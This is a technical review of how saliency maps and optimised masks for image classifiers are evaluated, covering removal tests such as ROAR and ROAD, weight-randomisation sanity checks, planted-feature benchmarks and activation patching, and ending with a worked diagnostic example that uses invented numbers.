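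The experiment used eight variants of Integrated Gradients and guided backprop. A reliable test should rank maps similarly whether it removes the most relevant or the least relevant pixels first. With a constant fill and retraining, the rank correlation between the two orders was −0.01, which means no agreement. With the new fill, it was 0.61.

The new fill also made retraining less important. The correlation between rankings with and without retraining rose from 0.15 to 0.84 when the most relevant pixels were removed first, and from 0.09 to 0.94 when the least relevant were. Rong and colleagues therefore dropped retraining and called the test ROAD (remove and debias). It took 33 seconds per method on CIFAR-10, compared with 65 minutes for ROAR.

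ROAD tests the original network without retraining it, so it is more relevant to a saliency map than ROAR. But interpolation can't make every edited picture look natural. It fills a large hole with a smooth surface computed from the surrounding pixels, which resembles a blurred patch. Unlike Gaussian blur, this fill uses nothing from inside the hole, so ROAD is still a useful check on a mask that relied on colours left by the blur.

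### SEAMS against older methods

The SEAMS search gives each pixel a positive number u and turns these numbers into a mask:

m = clip(α·u / mean(u))

The budget α sets the average mask value before clipping to the range from 0 to 1. With four pixels, u = (4, 1, 0.5, 0.5) and α = 0.25, the mask is about (0.67, 0.17, 0.08, 0.08). Raising the first entry of u to 10 changes the mask to about (0.83, 0.08, 0.04, 0.04). Because the total before clipping is fixed, raising one pixel's mask value lowers the others, which pushes the mask towards zeros and ones.

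The fill for a fully removed pixel takes a share α from a distorted copy of the picture and the rest from a heavily blurred copy. At each step, the search draws new distorted copies by rotating, swirling and recolouring the original, among other changes. It minimises the squared difference between the network's outputs for the edited and original pictures, plus 2α. α falls during the search, so the fill can end up as almost pure blur. For a sample of ten pictures and the network ViT-B/16, the final α averaged 0.015.

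The table gives results for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that divides a picture into 16-by-16-pixel patches. DAVE and LeGrad are gradient-based methods for vision transformers. The two "kept" columns show the average probability of the target class, in percent. The other columns are area scores, for which higher is better except in the last column.

| Map | Grey fill, least relevant removed first | ROAD, top 10% kept | ROAD, top 20% kept | ROAD, least relevant removed first | ROAD, most relevant removed first |
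|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAMS | 68.1 | 74.2 | 80.2 | 80.2 | 39.7 |
| DAVE | 61.9 | 56.4 | 70.7 | 76.7 | 64.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 54.0 | 51.0 | 75.3 | 83.1 | 51.2 |
| iGOS++ | 59.3 | 42.8 | 67.5 | 76.2 | 27.4 |
| Input times gradient | 41.7 | 27.5 | 64.8 | 79.6 | 55.1 |
| LeGrad | 56.4 | 26.0 | 53.4 | 71.3 | 23.2 |
| Extremal perturbations | 55.7 | 23.7 | 47.7 | 70.4 | 44.4 |
| SmoothGrad | 40.2 | 14.3 | 38.8 | 65.8 | 52.7 |

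Optimised masks don't consistently score better than gradient attributions. With 10% of the pixels kept, SEAMS clearly scores best, but Integrated Gradients beats iGOS++, and even input times gradient beats extremal perturbations. When the most relevant pixels are removed first, iGOS++ beats SEAMS, and LeGrad beats both.

The paper calls the grey-fill test "deletion", but the test removes the least relevant pixels first, the reverse of Petsiuk and colleagues' test. A high score means that the most relevant pixels are enough to preserve the class. The paper also reports an insertion score, on which SEAMS again ranks first, with 64.9. This result adds little independent support, because revealing the top 30% of pixels on a grey background gives the same picture as removing the bottom 70%.

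The SEAMS team tested its own method, and the tests that keep a small region closely match the method's objective. Extremal perturbations also search for a region that preserves the class on a blurred background, but they did badly when only 10% of the pixels remained, so a matching objective evidently doesn't guarantee a good score. Results varied widely between pictures, with standard deviations of 24 percentage points for SEAMS and 35 for Integrated Gradients in the 10% test.

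### Scattered and compact regions

The shape of the kept region may explain part of the gap. The SEAMS team ran two controls on 100 pictures with a smaller transformer, ViT-S/16. Keeping 10% of the pixels at random gave an average class probability of 51.6%, while keeping a box in the centre gave 13.5%. SEAMS reached 58.8%, not far above the random pixels, and Integrated Gradients reached 28.3%.

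Random pixels do well because ROAD can interpolate between them. When one pixel in ten remains, neighbours are typically about three pixels apart, so the filled picture resembles a low-resolution version of the original. When the remaining pixels form a compact region, ROAD has no nearby pixels to interpolate from in the rest of the image. This puts extremal perturbations at a disadvantage because they have to be smooth, and it may account for part of their low score. The centre box is an imperfect comparison because it can miss the object entirely.

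Shape has the opposite effect when a test removes pixels. If the removed pixels are scattered, their neighbours still carry much of the same information, but removing a solid block destroys it. To test whether this makes blurry maps score better, Song and colleagues blurred existing saliency maps and reran ROAR and ROAD on three datasets. Blurring improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81, although some of the differences were small.

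Blurring a map can't add information about the network, because it uses only the map. Song and colleagues also give an extreme example in which the label depends only on the first of two pixels, and a map marks whichever pixel the network appears to use. A fixed map that always marks the first pixel contains no information about the network, but it gets a better ROAR score because ROAR then always removes the only pixel that determines the label.

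Optimised masks are often smooth and compact, so removal tests probably give them inflated scores compared with a raw gradient map. A simple control would be to move or mirror each mask within the picture and repeat the test. This keeps the mask's shape and area but changes what it covers, so a large change in score would be better evidence that the original location matters.

### Longer searches and different networks

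Optimising a SEAMS mask for longer can worsen its score on one test while improving it on another. On 100 pictures, the class probability with 10% of the pixels kept was 79.6% after both 50 and 200 steps, but 73.1% after 500. The grey-fill score improved from 64.9 to 68.3 between 50 and 500 steps.

The likely reason is that a longer search produces a smaller, more nearly binary mask. If a mask gives clearly high values to only 2% of the pixels, a test that keeps 10% has to fill the other 8% with pixels whose values are close to zero. These pixels can determine the result even though their order had little effect on the search objective. Testing each mask at its own area would be fairer to a method that selects one region, but it would make methods with different areas harder to compare.

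The masks were fairly stable from run to run. Across five random seeds for ViT-S/16, with the class probability as the target, the average correlation between masks was 0.84. The average correlation between masks for ViT-S/16 and the convolutional ConvNeXt-Tiny was only 0.27, so random variation in the search is unlikely to explain most of the difference between the two networks' masks.

Masks made for one network also worked fairly well on the other. With 10% of the pixels kept, masks made for ViT-S/16 preserved an average class probability of 53.6% on ConvNeXt-Tiny, compared with 58.8% on ViT-S/16 itself. Masks made for ConvNeXt-Tiny preserved 60.3% on ViT-S/16, compared with 67.7% on ConvNeXt-Tiny. The SEAMS team concludes that the two networks rely on different evidence. However, many pictures contain several regions that are each enough to identify the class, so each search may have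 found a different region that both networks can use.

The transfer results also bear on the circularity objection, because an artefact that exploits one network's quirks should work less well on another. They are decent evidence that most of the preserved probability doesn't come from such artefacts. They don't show that the mask explains the network it came from, since a region that shows the object clearly could help almost any classifier. Random pixels also reached 43.9% on ConvNeXt-Tiny, so part of the apparent transfer comes from how ROAD fills in the removed pixels.

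### Do the tests rank methods in the same order?

Sarpong and Commey report that evaluations on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful. The results for Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad show how much the order can change:

| Test | Integrated Gradients | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Hooker and colleagues, ROAR | No better than random pixels | No better than random pixels |
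| Rong and colleagues, constant fill with retraining, most relevant first | 1st of 4 | 4th of 4 |
| Rong and colleagues, new fill with retraining, most relevant first | 2nd of 4 | 1st of 4 |
| *What Pixels Are Enough?*, ROAD, top 10% kept | 4th of 10 | 10th of 10 |
| *What Pixels Are Enough?*, ROAD, least relevant first | 1st of 10 | 10th of 10 |
| *What Pixels Are Enough?*, ROAD, most relevant first | 6th of 10 | 7th of 10 |

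Some of these differences come from the networks, datasets and versions of the methods. For example, Rong and colleagues' four methods were all variants of Integrated Gradients, including one that applied SmoothGrad's averaging to it. But these factors can't explain the difference between the last two rows, which use the same network, pictures and maps. Integrated Gradients moves from first place to sixth when the only change is whether the test removes the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked pixels first.

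## Judging maps against known answers

Removal tests can rank the same maps in opposite orders, and the tests can't show which order is right. Researchers have therefore looked for cases where they know beforehand how a correct map should behave. They can erase what a network has learned and check whether its map changes, or train a network on pictures in which only one region reveals the class and check whether the map highlights that region.

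### Randomising the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether maps depend on what a network has learned. They made maps for a trained network, replaced its weights with random numbers and made the maps again. A map that hardly changes can't help reveal what the network learned. In the main version of the test, they replaced the weights in stages, starting with the layer that produces the class scores and working down towards the input until no trained weights remained.

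The experiment used Inception v3 on ImageNet and smaller networks on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothes).

| Map | After randomising the weights |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Changes |
| Grad-CAM | Changes |
| Gradient times input | Looks similar, but the signs change |
| Integrated Gradients | Looks similar, but the signs change |
| Guided backprop | Hardly changes |
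| Guided backprop multiplied by Grad-CAM | Hardly changes |

In a second experiment, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels and trained networks to over 95% accuracy on the shuffled training set, which requires memorising the labels. The maps from the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM again changed substantially. The guided backprop map changed somewhat but still marked most of the digit, so a reader could easily have accepted it as an explanation.

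Gradient times input maps look similar after a network's weights are randomised because one of the two factors is the input image. MNIST digits have a background of zero, so the product is zero there for any network, trained or random, and the shape of the digit remains visible in the map. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the original and new maps fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, but only when the comparison kept the signs. With absolute values, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks had been randomised.

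Adebayo and colleagues did not test optimised masks, but their point about products also applies to blur. One factor of the mask gradient is the difference between the picture and its blurred copy, which is largest along edges whatever the network has learned. A mask search also depends on things other than the network, such as the starting disc and the smoothness penalty.

### Masks for a randomised network

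Fong and colleagues ran the test on extremal perturbations. They randomised VGG16 step by step from its last layer to its first, and searched for masks that preserve the class inside the region and suppress it outside. The masks changed clearly. This is some evidence that the search does more than outline whatever object is in the picture, but the paper shows example pictures and gives no similarity scores.

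The test also needs a baseline for the search, because a new random seed can change a mask even when the network stays the same. Suppose two runs on the trained network give masks with a correlation of 0.5, and a run on the randomised network gives a mask that has a correlation of 0.4 with each of them. Most of the change would then come from the search, not from randomising the weights.

A deletion mask could also pass this test simply because the random network's mask is blank. A random network with 1,000 classes is likely to give each class a probability near 0.001. Blurring can't lower that by much, so the area penalty leaves the mask blank. A blank mask is very different from the trained network's mask, even if the latter marks the wrong region.

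### What a pass is worth

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that pure noise passes the test. One of the similarity measures that Adebayo and colleagues used, SSIM, contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a small patch, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and C is negligible, two maps with a covariance of 0.6 get 0.6. Two independent noise maps have a covariance of zero and get about 0, which counts as an excellent result, although neither map has anything to do with the network. Gradients in deep ReLU networks can resemble noise, as Balduzzi and colleagues found, so the plain gradient may owe part of its success to being noisy.

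Binder and colleagues also point out that a correct map shouldn't change completely when only the upper layers are randomised, because the lower layers still process the picture as before. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the network as a whole can't respond to it either. A faithful map leaves the lake blank before and after randomisation, which raises the similarity score. The map should also stay similar if the network's behaviour does. In ResNet-34, skip connections carry signals past a randomised layer, and the class scores before and after randomising one layer were still clearly correlated.

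In their own comparison, guided backprop did badly on the weight randomisation test but clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients when they replaced patches of the picture with blur. This conflict is a good reason not to rank methods by randomisation alone. It doesn't show that guided backprop gives better explanations, because Song and colleagues found that just smoothing a map tends to improve its score in removal tests.

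Researchers still read too much into a map passing the randomisation test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomises a vision transformer's weights, finds that the rank correlation between the old and new maps is low, and takes this to suggest that the marked regions are what the model sees. But if we inverted every map, so that the least important pixels became the most important, the correlation would be exactly the same. The inverted maps would pass too, and a map and its inverse can't both be right. Passing shows that a map depends on the weights, which is necessary for most purposes, but not that the map is correct.

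A failed test can also be misleading. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of pictures confounds the test. An MNIST picture contains only a digit, so a random network may respond to the digit, as a trained network should. The two maps then look alike even if the method is perfectly sensitive to the network.

### Planting the evidence

Yona and Greenfeld built tasks that should each make a trained network rely on a different part of the picture. They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each MNIST picture, then trained one network to classify the addition and another to classify the digit. Both reached 99% accuracy. The networks receive the same pictures but perform different tasks, so a correct saliency method has to mark different things for each.

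They also joined pairs of ImageNet pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, in random positions, with only one picture in each pair determining the label. In the examples they show, the plain gradient and guided backprop both marked the deciding object, and the maps for random networks looked different. Guided backprop's earlier failure may therefore be partly due to the pictures used. They tested only these two methods, and the evidence is a set of examples judged by eye.

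Comparing two networks on the same picture would suit optimised masks particularly well. Anything in a mask that comes from the picture's edges, the starting disc or the penalties should appear for both networks, so the difference between the masks would show what came from each network. Yona and Greenfeld didn't try this comparison, and it still hasn't been done.

### A digit and a decoy

In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) reached a less favourable conclusion about the plain gradient. Their BlockMNIST pictures stack two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the class. The other is a decoy containing a square with diagonal lines, which is the same for both classes. Standard networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and their predictions stayed the same on almost every picture when the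 researchers set the decoy block to zero.

The plain gradient nevertheless marked both blocks. When the digit was always at the top, the gradient marked only the digit. Shah and colleagues call the problem feature leakage, because the gradient also marks places where the deciding feature appears in *other* pictures. In networks trained to resist adversarial changes, the gradient marked only the digit.

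A simplified version shows where the leakage comes from. Each input has ten numbers. One of the first five is the label, +1 or −1, and the other nine numbers are 0. A network that adds up the first five numbers classifies every input correctly, and its gradient is 1 at all five positions. Shah and colleagues prove more generally that, for very wide networks with one hidden layer and a little noise, there is a classifier with the largest possible margin whose gradient has the same size wherever the signal could appear and is zero everywhere else.

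This gradient correctly describes sensitivity, because a small change at any of the five positions would change the sum. But it doesn't show which position holds the evidence in this input. Removal does, because setting the +1 to zero changes the output, while the other positions are already zero. A deletion mask with a fill of zero would mark only the signal, and so would gradient times input. As with the earlier linear classifier, the plain gradient fails to locate the evidence because it ignores the fill, not because of nonlinearity.

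BlockMNIST is less simple because the decoy block isn't empty. But if removing the decoy hardly changes the output, the area penalty should keep it out of a deletion mask. This is the best hint in these benchmarks that a mask could succeed where the plain gradient fails. It is only a hint because the main experiments tested plain gradients and no masks, and an unchanged prediction doesn't guarantee an unchanged probability. With two classes, the network must also assign a picture without a digit to one of them, and for that class removing the digit might not lower the probability at all.

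Shah and colleagues also checked ordinary datasets, using a score called DiffROAR. They kept only the k% of pixels with the largest gradients in each image, set the rest to zero and trained a new network on the results. They then trained another new network the same way, keeping the k% of pixels with the smallest gradients instead. The score is the first network's accuracy minus the second's. A random ranking should score about zero.

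| Dataset and network | DiffROAR for the plain gradient |
|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers), small fully connected network | Positive at every k below 100% |
| Fashion MNIST, small fully connected network | No better than random at most values of k |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | Negative below k = 40% |
| ImageNet-10, ResNet-18 | Negative below k = 40% |

The negative results mean that the pixels with the largest gradients were *less* useful to a new network than those with the smallest. However, this score has the same weaknesses as ROAR. The BlockMNIST result is more convincing because it doesn't depend on retraining.

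It is also hard to reconcile with Yona and Greenfeld's paired pictures, where the deciding object also changed position, yet the plain gradient seemed to find it. They fine-tuned a network already trained on ImageNet, while BlockMNIST's decoy is made of lines much like a digit's, and either fact might explain the difference. The leakage might also not have shown up in their handful of examples.

### Artefacts that the network has to use

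A planted feature gives a known answer only if the network must use it. Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, compares attributions between models trained to give known relative importance to the same features, and reports that some methods are more likely than others to highlight unimportant features. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, object to part of this design because a network that classifies backgrounds may ignore a foreground object, even if the object predicts the label, when the background already predicts it perfectly. The benchmark would then penalise a map that correctly leaves the object blank.

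Zhou and colleagues avoid this by ensuring that only a change they made to the picture can predict its label. They took photographs of two similar bird species and assigned the labels at random, so the birds themselves no longer predicted the label. They then altered part of each picture with a positive label by adding a watermark or pixel noise, blurring it, or changing its brightness or hue. A network that ignores the alteration has an expected accuracy of 50%. Of 100 networks trained this way, 70 exceeded 95% accuracy on the test pictures, which is practically impossible without using the altered region.

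They measured the share of the map's total absolute value that falls inside that region:

Attr% = Σ_{region} |s_i| / Σ_{all pixels} |s_i|

For these networks the share should be close to 100%. A random map would get 40% for a region that covers 40% of the picture. Zhou and colleagues tested the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME (which fits a simple model to the outputs for many partly hidden copies of the picture) and SHAP (which estimates each region's average contribution over many combinations of the others). None came consistently close to 100%, though SHAP did best, averaging 69% for regions covering 40% of the picture. Most methods also failed to mark the region more strongly as the network came to rely on it during training.

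The methods generally found a watermark more easily than the absence of one. A network can classify a picture as negative because it has no watermark, and a correct map then marks the place where the watermark would have been. Zhou and colleagues therefore count every place an alteration could occupy as a correct place to mark.

The benchmark included no optimised masks. Blurring removes pixel noise and most of a watermark, but it doesn't remove a blur, and it largely preserves the brightness and hue of a large region. For three of the five alterations, blurring the altered region might therefore remove nothing, even though the network relies entirely on that region. In a negative picture, blurring could even add the planted blur. The results of such a test would probably depend more on the fill than on the search, so it would be worth running each search with several fills.

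The share also suits soft maps better than masks. A binary mask that marks all of the altered region and nothing outside it scores 100%, but so does one that marks only a tenth of the region and nothing outside it. That is fair if a tenth is enough for the network, but the altered region shows only where the evidence can be, not how much of it the network needs. Koenen and Wright similarly argue that the analytic gradient of a known function is not a suitable reference for methods that divide up the output, since those methods measure something else.

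Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before explaining a real model, developers train one that is certain to use a known feature and check that their chosen method finds it. For example, someone planning to use a blur mask on X-rays could add a small printed letter to the images and see whether the mask lands on it.

### Birds with removable parts

*FunnyBirds* (2023) uses computer-generated pictures, which allow cleaner removals. It has 50,000 training pictures and 500 test pictures of 50 invented bird species. Each bird has a beak, wings, feet, eyes and a tail, and the dataset records which pixels belong to each part. Every complete bird has all five parts, so removing one never turns it into another species.

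Leaving the beak out of a picture removes it without adding a blurred patch or an inpainter's guess. The network can rely on any of the parts, and removing them shows which ones it uses. This allows an unusually direct test of an optimised mask. Five parts give only 32 combinations, so a researcher could run the network on all of them and find the smallest set whose removal suppresses the species prediction. A deletion mask is meant to answer the same question, but it depends on a search that can get stuck. Running every combination for the whole test set would take 16,000 runs of the network.

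Such birds are very different from photographs, and a method that works on them may fail on a photograph of a cluttered street. *AttributionLab* (2023) uses a fully synthetic setting. It accepts that such settings may look primitive, but defends them as a laboratory for examining methods before using them elsewhere. This seems right for ruling methods out. If a mask search can't find a planted feature in a simple picture, there is little reason to trust it on a hard one, but finding the feature is much weaker evidence that the search will work on hard pictures.

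### Two networks with the same mask

A mask that passes all these tests still does not show how the network computes its output. For example, one network could compute the earlier function min(1, a + b), where either piece of evidence is enough, as 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b), with a single hidden unit. Another could compute it as ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(a + b − 1), with two. Both networks give the same output for every a and b between 0 and 1.

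| With a = b = 1 | One hidden unit | Two hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient for each piece | 0 | 0 |
| Output after removing both pieces | 0 | 0 |
| Values of the hidden units | 0 | 2 and 1 |
| Guided backprop for each piece | 0 | 1 |
| Output after setting the last hidden unit to zero | 1 | 2 |

A mask search uses only the network's outputs for edited pictures and the derivatives of those outputs. Two networks that compute the same function therefore have the same objective value for every mask, and so the same best masks. The search also takes the same path on both if it begins with the same mask and random seed. Sarpong and Commey call a method implementation invariant if it gives the same attributions for models that compute the same function. Guided backprop is not, because it discards negative signals at the hidden units, which can differ between such models.

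Implementation invariance is desirable in a map that is supposed to describe the function, because such a map should depend on the weights only through the function they compute. In a ReLU network, for example, multiplying all the weights and the bias going into a hidden unit by 10 and dividing the weights going out by 10 leaves the function unchanged, so a good map should stay exactly the same. This also clarifies what weight randomisation can show, since changing the weights should change the map only if it changes the function.

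But the same property limits what we can learn from any such map. Blurring the spoon made GoogLeNet stop recognising the chocolate sauce, which is solid evidence that the output depends on the spoon. The network might contain a unit that detects spoons, or it might combine separate responses to a curved edge and a metallic shine. If both versions gave the same outputs for all edited pictures, no mask could distinguish them.

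### Replacing activations inside the network

Researchers have to intervene on the hidden units to tell such networks apart. In activation patching, they run the network on two inputs, such as a photograph with the spoon and one without. They copy one activation from the second run into the first, let the later layers recompute, and measure how the output changes. Fong and colleagues' channel masks also change internal activations, but by scaling them towards zero rather than inserting a value the network produced for a real input.

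Patching every component separately takes one run for each. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from a single backward pass:

estimated effect = (a′ − a) · ∂f/∂a

where a is the original activation and a′ is its replacement. This is the mask gradient again, with an activation in place of a pixel and a′ as the fill. Patching then supplies what input maps usually lack, a measured answer for each linear estimate.

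Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in language models and found that attribution patching can miss components with large effects. One cause is saturation in the attention layers, which use a softmax to decide how much each position in the text contributes. Suppose one of two positions scores 8 higher than the other, which gives it a weight of 0.9997. If a patch lowers this difference by 10, the weight falls by 0.88, but the estimate from the slope at the original point is a fall of only 0.003.

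The other cause is cancellation, which can happen when a component raises the output directly but lowers it through later layers. If the true effects are 1.0 and −0.6, replacing the component changes the output by 0.4. But an estimate of −1.0 for the second effect makes the total zero, so the component looks irrelevant. The corrected method, AtP*, recomputes the softmax instead of extrapolating it, and blocks the gradient through one layer at a time so that opposing effects don't always cancel.

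A linear estimate misses a real effect in these real networks, which supports the earlier explanation of saturated gradients. We can't infer from them how often this happens in image classifiers. The error bound in *When Attribution Patching Lies* failed more often in GPT-2 than in Gemma-2-2B, so the problem may vary between models. However, a failed bound doesn't necessarily mean that the estimate missed a component, and replacing an activation is a different intervention from blurring a photograph.

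Patching isn't a perfect reference either. Its result depends on the second input, just as a mask's result depends on its fill. Replacing one component at a time can also miss redundant evidence, as can occluding one region at a time.

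## Finding the cause of a disagreement on one image

Maps of the same prediction often conflict. Sarpong and Commey report that when Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks, the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) note in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that practitioners tend to fall back on personal preference when choosing between explanations.

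You can often narrow down the cause with a few dozen runs of the network. The five-step procedure here combines several checks, most of which have precedents, but no single source appears to use them all together.

All five steps use the same invented example, with made-up numbers. A network classifies a photograph of a bicycle under a clear sky. The plain gradient map marks the sky and the bicycle's basket, while an optimised deletion mask removes only the wheels.

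### Making the comparison fair

Both maps should explain the same trained network and the same output. The class score is the better starting point, because it leaves out the softmax. The next change is to replace the plain gradient with the mask gradient, computed with the fill that the mask search used. Its values should keep their signs, and adding them up within each region makes them comparable with the mask. (As before, this needs a fixed blurred copy, not variable-width blur.)

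Sarpong and Commey trace many disagreements between attribution methods to five choices: what counts as an absent feature, the reference image, the path, the distribution of perturbations, and the rule for passing relevance back through the network. It helps to write down these choices for each map before comparing the maps.

In the example, the class score is 12.0 and the search charges 0.4 for each 1% of the picture removed.

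| Region | Share of picture | Plain gradient | Mask gradient | Area penalty | Deletion mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | 40% | Strong | 0.0 | 16.0 | Keeps |
| Basket | 4% | Strong | 1.4 | 1.6 | Keeps |
| Front wheel | 6% | Weak | 0.4 | 2.4 | Removes |
| Rear wheel | 6% | Weak | 0.4 | 2.4 | Removes |

The sky is missing from the gradient map because blurring a smooth sky hardly changes it, so the blur fill caused that part of the disagreement. The basket's absence from the mask isn't surprising, since the penalty for removing it would slightly exceed the gain predicted from the gradient. The wheels are harder to explain, because the search would have kept them too if the network were linear in the mask.

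### From the original to the masked picture

The next step applies the mask gradually. If m* is the optimised mask, then

m_t = 1 − t·(1 − m*)

keeps the whole picture at t = 0 and applies the full mask at t = 1. The mask gradient predicts that the score will fall by 0.8·t, because the two wheels have values of 0.4 each.

| t | True score | Predicted score | First-order prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
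| 0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 11.8 | 11.8 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 10.9 | 11.6 | −0.7 |
| 0.75 | 7.6 | 11.4 | −3.8 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 11.2 | −6.2 |

The gradient is accurate for a faint blur but badly wrong for the full mask. A curve that starts flat and then drops steeply suggests saturation. A curve that drops steeply and then levels off fits pieces of evidence that work only in combination, but it may also level off because the score has little further to fall. Growing the mask outwards from the hubs instead of fading it in would change the shape of the curve but not the error at t = 1, because both routes end at the same image.

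A large error can also come from a gradient that is unusual at the exact starting point. To check this, we can draw a straight line between the two ends of the *true* curve. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) uses such a line to measure nonlinearity. It strengthens an adversarial attack up to twice the level that first causes a misclassification, then computes the mean squared gap between the actual change in score and the line.

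For the bicycle, that line gives 8.5 at the halfway point but the true score is 10.9, so the response is curved. If the true scores had stayed close to the line while the gradient's prediction was far off, an erratic local gradient would be the better explanation. In that case, averaging gradients over noisy copies of the photograph should bring the two maps closer.

### Changing the fill and the outline

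An artefact depends on a particular mask pattern, so its effect should weaken when the pattern changes. Evidence in a whole region should still affect the model's output when the mask uses a different fill or a slightly different outline.

| Edit | Class score |
|---|---|
| Wheels blurred, original mask | 5.0 |
| Wheels replaced with grey | 4.3 |
| Wheels replaced by an inpainter | 5.8 |
| Blur mask shifted by 3 pixels | 5.2 |
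| Blur mask with a smoothed outline | 5.3 |
| Same blur mask, moved onto the background | 11.6 |

These results make an artefact unlikely. The last row controls for the disturbance that the edit itself causes. If blurring two discs of background had also lowered the score to about 5, we could conclude little about the wheels from the earlier rows.

According to Schlegel and Hänsch, Bluecher and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of disturbance by rating occlusion methods on how confident the model remains in the reference class. They reasoned that an unnatural fill tends to lower this confidence. The rating is a sensible way to compare fills on the same region, but a high rating could also mean that the fill left evidence for the class in the image.

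The outline is worth testing separately from the fill because both can affect the map. Schlegel and Hänsch also varied the patches in their flood maps, from small squares to large overlapping ones and irregular segments that follow the image's structure, and this changed the relevance maps.

If the score recovers when an inpainter fills the masked region, the mask may be an artefact, or the inpainter may have drawn new wheels.

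### Restarting the search

A single search can stop at a poor mask, so the next step is to repeat the search from different starting points with the same settings. The loss is the class score plus the area penalty.

| Starting mask | Regions removed at the end | Class score | Area penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact picture | None | 12.0 | 0 | 12.0 |
| Central disc | Both wheels | 5.0 | 4.8 | 9.8 |
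| Everything blurred | Both wheels | 5.0 | 4.8 | 9.8 |
| Random | Both wheels and basket | 3.6 | 6.4 | 10.0 |

The search that started from the intact picture got stuck, so its blank mask isn't evidence that nothing in the picture matters. The search from a random start reached a loss only 0.2 higher than the best, so the original mask left out the basket by a narrow margin. A slightly lower area penalty would have included it. The original mask therefore doesn't show that the basket is irrelevant.

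### Removing regions singly and together

Finally, we can blur each region alone and then in combination, and compare each joint drop with the sum of the separate ones.

| Regions blurred | Class score | Drop | Sum of separate drops | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front wheel | 11.4 | 0.6 | – | – |
| Rear wheel | 11.5 | 0.5 | – | – |
| Basket | 10.5 | 1.5 | – | – |
| Both wheels | 5.0 | 7.0 | 1.1 | +5.9 |
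| Front wheel and basket | 9.9 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0 |
| Rear wheel and basket | 10.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| All three | 3.6 | 8.4 | 2.6 | +5.8 |

The wheels are largely redundant, because removing one barely changes the network's output while the other is visible. A clearly negative difference would have indicated joint evidence instead. The basket contributes about the same amount whether or not a wheel is missing, so its effect is close to additive.

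Testing every combination of regions takes seven removals for three regions and 1,023 for ten. For ten regions, testing only single regions and pairs takes 55 removals, but this can miss redundancy among three or more. If any one of three regions is enough to support the prediction, removing two of them changes almost nothing. Removing every region in the mask and then restoring one region at a time would reveal this redundancy.

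The choice of regions also affects the answer. Schlegel and Hänsch cite Pihlgren and Främling (2025), who found that how a method divides and samples the image can affect the explanation more than how it calculates the attributions. Treating both wheels as one region, for example, would have hidden the redundancy.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues for attributing an output to groups of features, because ordinary feature attribution fails when even one group of features is correlated. For the bicycle, assigning a drop of 7.0 to the pair of wheels describes the network better than splitting it between them in any proportion.

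### From results to diagnoses

The table is also a synthesis. Several rows can apply to the same photograph. Here, the fill explains the sky, the area penalty explains the basket, and redundancy explains the wheels.

| Result | Likely diagnosis | What to check before accepting it |
|---|---|---|
| The maps agree once they use the same output, fill and signs | They measured different things | Whether either map ignores evidence against the class |
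| The fair maps differ, but the prediction error stays near zero | The penalties or a poor search | Restart with weaker penalties |
| The error is large for the probability but small for the log-odds | The softmax | Whether a rival class's score changed |
| The error grows with t and the true curve bends | Real nonlinearity | Whether the bend remains with another fill |
| The gradient is wrong even for small steps, but the true curve is nearly straight | An erratic local gradient | Average it over noisy copies |
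| The effect disappears after a shift, a smoother outline or a change of fill | An artefact | Whether the new fill added or left evidence |
| Restarts end at clearly different losses | A poor search | Keep the mask with the lowest loss and test it |
| The joint drop exceeds the sum of the separate drops | Redundancy | Restore one region at a time |
| The joint drop is smaller than the sum | Joint evidence | Whether the output had already reached its minimum |

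Schlegel and Hänsch report a warning from Krishna and colleagues that explanations can agree with each other and still be wrong. The removals are therefore worth running even when the two maps agree.

### Infidelity and sensitivity-n

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, turn the prediction error into a score for a whole map. If Φ is the map and I is a change subtracted from the input x, then

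infidelity = average over I of [I·Φ − (f(x) − f(x − I))]²

The dot product is the fall in output that the map predicts, and the other term is the actual fall. When Φ is the gradient and I is a single removal, infidelity is the squared first-order prediction error. For the bicycle mask, it is 6.2², or about 38, at t = 1 and zero at t = 0.25. The map's score therefore depends almost entirely on which changes we test it on.

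Yeh and colleagues show that the choice of changes to the input also determines which map has the lowest infidelity. For vanishingly small changes to single pixels, that map is the gradient. For removing one input at a time, multiplying the map by the input gives occlusion. For a general mixture of changes, the map is a least-squares fit.

Suppose we care equally about removing the front wheel, the rear wheel and both. The best map with one number per wheel gives about 2.57 to the front wheel and 2.47 to the rear. It predicts a drop of 2.57 for removing the front wheel, when the true drop is 0.6, and 5.03 for removing both, when the true drop is 7.0. All three predictions are wrong by about 1.97.

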